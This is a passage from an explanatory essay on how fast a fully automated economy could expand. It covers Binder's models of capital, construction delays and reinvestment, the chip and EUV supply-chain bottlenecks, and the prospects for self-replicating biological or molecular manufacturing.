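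For the last row, Binder used the AI model to list the main parts of each kind of capital good and estimate how much lighter they could be. The estimates limthe weight saving to a factor of 1.5 for computers and much less for some structures. He calls the individual estimates ballpark figures but trusts the total more, because the function of most capital goods leaves little room for redesign. These limits account for up to 0.17 of the growth rate, about half of it from buildings. An engineer could check them one product at a time. Until someone does, the slower end of Binder's range is better supported than the faster end.

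### Cheaper capital with the same delays

Binder's faster methods make capital cheaper, but each new plant still takes time to build. He uses a simple equation to show why this matters more as growth speeds up. Let r be the output of each unit of capital per year, all of it reinvested, and T the delay before new capital starts work. The plants that open today come from output the industry produced T years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT). So

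g = r × e^(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the delay more costly. With T at half a year, the equation gives:

| Output per unit of capital, r | Growth without delay | Growth with the delay | Doubling time with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1.13 | 7 months |
| 10 | 10 | 2.65 | 3 months |
| 100 | 100 | 5.72 | 6 weeks |

If capital becomes ten times cheaper, so that r rises from 1 to 10, growth rises less than fourfold. If capital becomes a hundred times cheaper, growth rises only eightfold. For growth to rise tenfold when capital becomes ten times cheaper, the builder would also have to cut the delay tenfold, from six months to 18 days.

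Longer delays reduce the gain further. Money spent on the $20 billion fab's building produces nothing for two years on average. If all capital had the same delay, a tenfold fall in its cost would raise growth from 0.43 to 1.10, or 2.6-fold. For a builder who wants to expand quickly, shortening the delays in construction, qualification and yield improvement could therefore help as much as making the machines cheaper.

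### Better technology

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about how fast an energy system could reproduce itself if it were no longer limited to existing methods. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it produces as much energy in ten days as it took to make. An industry that runs on such panels can't grow faster than the panels can supply the energy to replace themselves and make more.

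Binder sketches a solar power system designed to last one year. The panels are thin plastic film that machines roll out over the ground and staple down. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make its materials. When he also includes the factories that make the system and the time needed to build them, the shortest doubling time is 16 days.

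The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet mass-produces and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Claude helped with the design and sized the factories.

Energy is only one limit, so the 16 days don't apply to the whole economy. With existing methods and fossil fuels, Binder finds that free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He also says robots and silicon chips need longer supply chains, which might constrain growth more and are harder to analyse from first principles. His solar design needs a fab for simple power switches. That fab would have to run for 151 days before as much energy had passed through it as it took to build, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell.

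### Starting from today's economy

An economy can grow at the Von Neumann rate only when it has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops, houses and offices for that, and too few machine builders. The second part of the series estimates how long shifting to the right mix would take.

In Binder's simplest version, a new automated industry reinvests all its output and also receives a fixed investment, i, from the rest of the economy each year. After t years its capital is

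K = (i ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose g is 0.6 and each dollar of yearly output needs $3 of capital. If the new industry receives 13% of national output each year, roughly the share the United States spends on physical capital, it matches the rest of the economy after 4.5 years. If it receives only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Cutting the investment 130-fold delays that point by only eight years because most of the growth comes from the new industry's own output.

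This overstates how easily an economy can redirect its investment, since a house builder's output isn't much use for making lathes. Binder's fuller model tracks 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at its present level. The machinery and metal industries can double their production within months because they are small compared with the industries that could supply them. Electricity is much slower, taking 2.4 years to double in the model even when plants run around the clock and new ones open instantly. If new plants open after a half-year delay and half of output is invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next another 2.3. Converting existing buildings and machines saves at most a few months, since people are still using most of them and many of the buildings are houses.

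A yearly doubling of industrial capital applies to an economy several years after full automation. A builder that wants its first new fabs within three years depends more on existing toolmakers and power companies than on the long-run doubling rate.

### Where the fabs are in the tables

Several readers of the series suspected that chips would be the bottleneck. They argued that the chip supply chain is complicated and has long lead times, so spending more might not expand it quickly, and that EUV machines could be especially hard to make in larger numbers.

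Binder, writing as djbinder, replies that chip-making is a small share of the capital needed by the growing economy he describes, even if it costs far more than he assumes. He adds that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. But he says he hasn't studied the question in detail and could be missing a bottleneck hidden within a larger sector.

Binder's purchase tables list semiconductors separately, but his figures for capital per dollar of output come from about 70 broad industries, so a leading-edge fab gets the same capital intensity as an average electronics plant. This may not be far wrong. A $20 billion fab that sells 600,000 wafers a year at $30,000 each has $1.11 of capital per dollar of annual sales, which is not extreme for heavy industry.

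The assumptions about delays are more doubtful. Binder's third part assumes that AI would cut the time a wafer spends in a fab from 90 days to about 30. Engineers could probably do that for a few priority wafers, but doing it for all of them might require many more machines. Binder also leaves out order backlogs, because they reflect how many customers are waiting rather than how long a machine takes to make. That is reasonable for an economy that has already adjusted, but ASML's customers would still have to wait at the start.

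A builder that wants mainly computing power would also need far more chips than Binder's economy, in which data centres make up 0.5% of output. It could still expand general industry first and build fabs later, as in the example with $5 trillion of fabs, but only if general industry can learn to make EUV mirrors and light sources. Under ASML's plans, the world's stock of EUV machines would take more than three years to double. An economy that doubled its steel every year could not make leading-edge chips any faster unless it also expanded the EUV supply chain more quickly or did without it.

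### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of this objection. If a product requires many different tasks, improving most of them helps little once the remaining ones, the "weak links", limit output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American data to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. Automation has therefore raised growth mainly by moving tasks from workers to machines, which improve faster. They argue that weak links will still prevent AI from causing explosive growth, though they describe their numbers as preliminary.

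The objection is strongest if some tasks still require people. Binder answers that workers whose other tasks are automated can move to the ones that remain. If one task in 20 still requires people, production can grow 20-fold before workers run short. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years, and he expects AI to learn the last tasks by then.

This works if the remaining task is something most people can do. If it takes years of experience with one kind of machine, former shop assistants can't learn it quickly, and growth would stop well before the 20-fold limit. Lee's worry about knowledge that exists only in fab engineers' heads is an example.

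The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti study key sectors of the American economy, in which people buy services as well as machines. Binder counts only physical output and says his result doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. An economy could double its steel and machinery every year while people's incomes grew much more slowly. Binder's result depends on weak links in the production of machinery, and fabs are plausibly one of them.

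### Possible or likely

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That is a fair description of the calculation, because the Von Neumann rate is a maximum and assumes that AI can already do every job in the industries concerned. We can't infer whether or when AI will be able to do so from data on what steel mills bought in 2017.

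Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. He is more confident about what would follow if full automation did happen. He expects regulation to slow the expansion but not stop it, because any country that allowed robot factories would soon outproduce those that banned them. He makes a similar case against voluntary restraint in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the interview that Grilo was discussing.

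Competition also gives owners a reason to consume less of their output. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would still double every 20 months. But if one of two equal rivals reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice as much industry after two years. This reasoning assumes that the rivals can buy or make everything they need. A country without access to EUV machines could double its steel and robots every year and still have to compute with older chips.

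## Replacing the factory with biological or molecular production

Every factory discussed so far needs other factories to make its machines, and some of those supply chains run through a single company that polishes EUV mirrors. An algal cell about a thousandth of a millimetre wide has no such supply chain. It makes all its own parts using sunlight, air, water and a few minerals, and can divide in less than a day. If a builder could make machines and chips in a similar way, the present price of a fab would be a very poor guide to the builder's costs.

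### The case from living things

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe algae as solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Inside each cell, machines called ribosomes read genetic instructions and link small molecules called amino acids into proteins. A ribosome can build any protein given the right instructions, and some proteins make other materials, such as bone and wood.

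Yudkowsky and Soares think a good engineer could do much better than evolution. Evolution changes a design in small steps, and each step usually has to be useful by itself. It also builds mostly with proteins, which hold their folded shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. An engineer could change many parts at once and choose stronger materials.

Their main technical source is *Nanosystems* (1992) by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. He proposed mechanosynthesis, in which tiny machines carry reactive molecules to chosen places on a workpiece, where they bond. He designed a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares summarise the book as saying that such machines could double their number every hour and then work together to build large objects, including power plants. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes a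 desktop factory that could cheaply produce a laptop with a billion processors.

Forethought treats nanotechnology as the third stage of an industrial explosion, after AI-directed human labour and robot factories. It uses animals to estimate how fast this stage could go, because they have brains and can do more complicated things than bacteria.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions |
|---|---|
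| Fast-growing bacteria | 20 minutes to a few hours |
| Algae | less than a day |
| Fruit flies | about a day |
| Rats | about 6 weeks |

Forethought also extends the learning curve for robots. The world has built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, while 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion at 100 watts each. Production would grow a billionfold on the way to that number. If doubling takes a year at first, the doubling time would fall to a few hours at the middle estimate of the learning rate and a few days at the slowest. The fastest estimate gives less than a second, which mainly shows how unreliable it is to extend a learning curve so far.

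Present prices would be almost irrelevant even to an industry that doubled every six weeks, as the rats do, because it could build something ten times as expensive by growing for another 20 weeks first. With daily doubling, the extra wait would be a little over three days.

### Why smaller machines work faster

A robot arm that moves its hand one metre at one metre per second needs a second for each movement. An arm one-fifth as long, moving at the same speed, needs a fifth of a second. Its parts weigh 125 times less, but so does the arm. For a machine of length L,

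output per kilogram of machine ∝ (mass of a part × movements per second) ÷ mass of the machine ∝ (L³ × 1/L) ÷ L³ = 1/L

A machine one-fifth the size therefore processes its own weight in parts five times as fast. Small things also have more surface area relative to their weight, so they can absorb materials and get rid of heat faster. A sphere one micrometre wide has a million times as much surface area per unit of volume as a sphere one metre wide.

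Animals show a weaker version of this effect. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the time organisms take to reproduce grows with the fourth root of their mass. A rat weighs roughly 300,000 times as much as a fruit fly, so it should take about 23 times as long to reproduce. Forethought's figures give a ratio of about 35.

Drexler's earlier book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), applies the argument to molecular machines. He imagined an assembler of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so it can copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Growing a millionfold takes 20 doublings, or about five and a half hours. (Freitas and Merkle use the same copying time but give 200,000 seconds for a millionfold increase, which is ten times too long.) Drexler based the assembler's speed on the fastest enzymes, which carry out about a million simple reactions a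 second. A bacterial ribosome is much slower, adding about 20 amino acids, or a few hundred atoms, a second.

The engineer Carl Feynman applies the same reasoning to ordinary metalworking. Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, proposes the Autofac, a metal box one metre on each side with robot arms, a lathe, a mill and other tools at one-fifth of their normal size. He estimates that a machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in a machine shop. The small tools cut this to a fifth, and working around the clock cuts it to a quarter of that. He then doubles the result because the robots would be clumsy:

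1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

The one-year figure comes from the price of the machines and a conversation with one machinist. If the work really took five years, the Autofac would need six months to copy itself. Size also affects some processes very differently:

| Process | Effect of a machine one-fifth the size |
|---|---|
| Cutting and moving parts | Five times as fast for the machine's weight |
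| Electric motors | They take up a larger share of the machine |
| Ovens | They lose at least five times as much heat for each kilogram inside |
| Melting steel | Too much heat escapes from small batches; Feynman guesses a minimum of one cubic metre |
| Growing or etching a film on a wafer | No faster, because the time depends on the film's thickness |
| Printing a chip pattern | No faster with the same light, because each spot needs the same dose |

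The last two rows matter most for a fab, because a chip's features are already tiny.

The Autofac also can't make its own electronics. Each copy needs steel and a one-kilogram "starter pack" of parts from the ordinary economy. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs after three years. Half of them would appear in the last five weeks, so suppliers would have to deliver 500 million sets of electronics in that time. The world makes about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, or 115 million in five weeks. One reader replied that Feynman had underestimated the share of the total effort that goes into the starter packs. That seems right, and it means the Autofac could make machine tools very cheap while chips remained expensive.

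### What organisms can and cannot make

Fruit flies show that a complex machine can reproduce in days, but not that such a machine could make a motor, a steel beam or a processor. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes this objection. It accepts the flies as an existence proof but calls the analogy weak evidence about what AI could build. Forethought concedes that flies can't follow arbitrary instructions, because nobody can write a program for a fly's brain.

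Binder, who calculated how fast a solar power system could reproduce itself, points out that the fastest algae can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or send energy over long distances. A molecular system that did these things would also need conductors and batteries. He expects such a system to double in weeks, though he can't rule out a doubling time of several days for energy production if the system does all its work locally.

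Animal doubling times also leave out the food supply. A rat eats about 20 grams a day, or nearly three times its own weight in six weeks, and the grain takes months to grow. A rat colony can keep doubling every six weeks only if someone else provides twice as much food each time, much as a car assembly plant can expand quickly only if its suppliers do. Algae are a better comparison because they make their own food.

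Living things make some useful materials. Single-celled algae called diatoms grow patterned shells of silica, the main ingredient of glass, and some bacteria grow tiny magnets. Brains are the best evidence for the optimists, because an animal grows a very efficient computer from food. But neurons switch tens of millions of times more slowly than transistors, and an AI company can't copy its software onto a brain. Running existing AI systems would still require something much more like a chip.

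Fast-growing cells don't necessarily make a cheap factory either. In 2025 the company Qore opened a $300 million plant in Iowa where engineered bacteria turn corn sugar into about 65,000 tonnes a year of butanediol, an ingredient of plastics and stretchy fabrics. The plant cost about $4,600 per tonne of yearly capacity, nearly five times as much as Nucor's planned steel mill. The bacteria multiply almost for free, but the plant needs sterile tanks to grow them in and equipment to separate the butanediol from the broth. An organism that grew in open ponds and released a pure product would avoid much of this cost.

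### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could never work. He thought that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold the atom it was adding and also guide the atoms around it. The many molecular fingers this required would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because the atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

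He also calculated that a lone assembler would be useless for making anything large. About 30 grams of material might contain 6 × 10²³ atoms. At a billion atoms a second, one assembler would need 19 million years to place them. Smalley recognised that self-reproduction would solve this problem. After 50 doublings, about 10¹⁵ assemblers could together place the same atoms in half a second. The case for cheap molecular manufacturing therefore depends on assemblers that can copy themselves.

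Drexler replied in a published exchange of letters in 2003 that his designs had no such fingers and would instead bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Freitas and Merkle also argue that the ribosome has neither problem, and that even if some reactions fail, many others may work. The ribosome is a convincing counterexample to the claim that no machine can build precise structures by positioning molecules.

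Smalley's second objection is harder to answer with biology. Ribosomes and most enzymes work in water, and he pointed out that living things can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work in a vacuum, where they could handle chemicals that react with water. But no organism works that way, so the evidence for these machines comes from calculations.

One of those calculations concerns random motion. At any temperature above absolute zero, atoms jiggle, and a molecular arm jiggles with them. Its typical error is

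error = √(kT ÷ s)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm would rarely miss its target. An arm with a hundredth of that stiffness would wander by 0.2 nanometres and could easily hit the wrong atom. This is why Drexler wanted stiff materials like diamond, and why it is so hard to start with soft ones like protein.

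Cells tolerate many errors. Ribosomes insert a wrong amino acid about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 they add, and the cell breaks down many of the faulty proteins. If a similar process made one transistor in 10,000 incorrectly, a processor with 80 billion transistors would contain eight million faulty ones. A builder could add spare circuits or test small blocks before joining them, as chipmakers already do to some extent, but both take extra material and time.

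Energy and heat also limit how fast molecular machinery could copy itself. Suppose it takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, roughly the average for the materials in an EUV machine. To copy itself in an hour, it would need 28 kilowatts per kilogram, while a person uses one to two watts per kilogram. If it ran on sunlight and captured 40 watts per square metre, as Binder's panels do on average, each kilogram would have to cover 700 square metres, in a layer little more than a micrometre thick. Drexler's proposed factory avoids most of this problem by starting with energy-rich chemicals, but another industry would have to supply them.

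### What researchers have built

Scientists can already move single atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to write the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which took about 22 hours. In 2016 a team at Delft University of Technology made a one-kilobyte memory by moving chlorine atoms on a copper surface. Software automated much of the process, and writing 64 bits took about ten minutes, or nine seconds per bit. Both teams worked at very low temperatures.

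This is great progress, but the method is still extremely slow. At ten seconds per atom, a single tip would need more than 300 years to build Drexler's billion-atom assembler. Placing just one atom for each transistor in an 80-billion-transistor processor would take 25,000 years. The method is already useful where a few atoms are enough. In 2025, an Australian team reported a processor with 11 quantum bits, made by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon with the same kind of microscope.

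Mechanosynthesis has advanced less. In 2003 a Japanese team used mechanical force alone to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back. Building Drexler's gears would take thousands of such steps, with different kinds of atoms and in three dimensions.

DNA is much faster because it assembles itself. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology folded a long strand of DNA into flat shapes about 100 nanometres wide by adding around 200 short strands that held it in place. One batch contains billions of copies, but the shapes have many small defects. In 2018 a German team found that a short strand belonging near the middle was present in 95% of the shapes, but one belonging at an edge was present in only 48%. If each of the 200 strands had a 95% chance of being present, only about one shape in 29,000 would be complete.

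DNA machines can also move molecules and copy simple patterns. A molecular walker built at the same institute in 2017 sorted six molecules on a small DNA surface in about a day. It took around five minutes per step, whereas kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. In another experiment that year, pairs of DNA tiles made more than seven million copies of themselves in 24 cycles, nearly doubling each time. The researchers controlled the temperature and light and supplied ready-made tiles, so the system copied only the arrangement of the tiles.

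DNA structures are also expensive by weight. Researchers in Munich estimated in 2017 that growing the strands in bacteria could lower the cost to roughly €200 a gram, which is still about 200 times the price of an EUV machine by weight.

Engineered cells start from something that already reproduces. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California made a bacterium with only 473 genes that doubled in about three hours. They synthesized its genome chemically but put it into an existing cell, which supplied the first ribosomes. Software has also become very good at designing new proteins. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory in Seattle made protein rings that fit around protein axles, although only random motion turned them.

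None of these systems can build an arbitrary machine from instructions. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes on his web page *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised July 2026) that molecular technology keeps improving but hasn't developed along Drexler's lines. Even researchers whom Drexler inspired have ended up with wetter, more random and more chemical methods, and Shalizi doesn't think stupidity or stubbornness explains this. He still expects powerful molecular technologies, but thinks they will look more like biology than clockwork.

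Earlier forecasts expected nanotechnology too soon. *Nanofactory*, a web page about Drexler-style manufacturing, quotes a prediction that networks of molecular devices would arrive after 2015 to 2020 and work in a far wider range of conditions than proteins do. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but the forecasters were predicting what human researchers would do.

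### Building the first one

A superhuman engineer would have to make the first molecular factory with existing tools. Freitas and Merkle describe one route, which the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959. A remote-controlled machine shop would make a quarter-size copy of itself, which would make a copy a quarter of its own size, and so on. Going from one metre to 100 nanometres would take 12 generations. Nobody has completed such a sequence, and each generation would face new problems because friction and stickiness matter more at small sizes.

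Another route starts with probe microscopes. Freitas and Merkle expect this to be very slow at first, because a large instrument has to move for every tiny part, so they would use it to make smaller, faster assemblers as soon as possible. They say that *Nanosystems* made a persuasive case that assemblers are feasible, but that building one would take a focused, well-funded project like the Apollo programme.

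Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to start with ribosomes. Engineered cells would make proteins, the proteins would make simple tools from stronger materials, and those would make better tools. A big advantage of this route is that its first factory already exists and costs almost nothing. The hard step is getting from soft proteins in water to stiff machinery that can place atoms accurately. They think this is mostly a design problem and don't expect the testing to take very long. They call this their best guess, and add that early superhuman AI might not be able to do it.

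The slow progress with DNA and proteins suggests that testing could take longer than expected. But a chemist can test millions of protein variants at once in a few tubes, and bacteria can make a new protein overnight. An AI could therefore run many more rounds of experiments in a year than it could in a fab, where each wafer takes 90 days.

A partial success might help ordinary fabs sooner. In 2020, researchers in China and the United States used DNA to line up carbon nanotubes, a possible material for future transistors, about 10 nanometres apart. If DNA or proteins could arrange the finest parts of a chip, a fab could use coarser lithography machines for the rest. But defects would first have to become far rarer.

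Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AI systems to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two, according to Epoch AI. Epoch replies that almost nobody has worked out how hard this would be. It cites rockets as a case where early calculations proved right. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and the first one reached space 41 years later. AI could shorten such a gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

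That gap matters far more than the cost of expanding production afterwards. Going from one gram of working machinery to a million tonnes takes 40 doublings, which would take less than six weeks at one doubling a day, or four and a half years at the rats' pace. If molecular machines can double in days, the time before they replace ordinary factories depends almost entirely on how long it takes to make the first gram.
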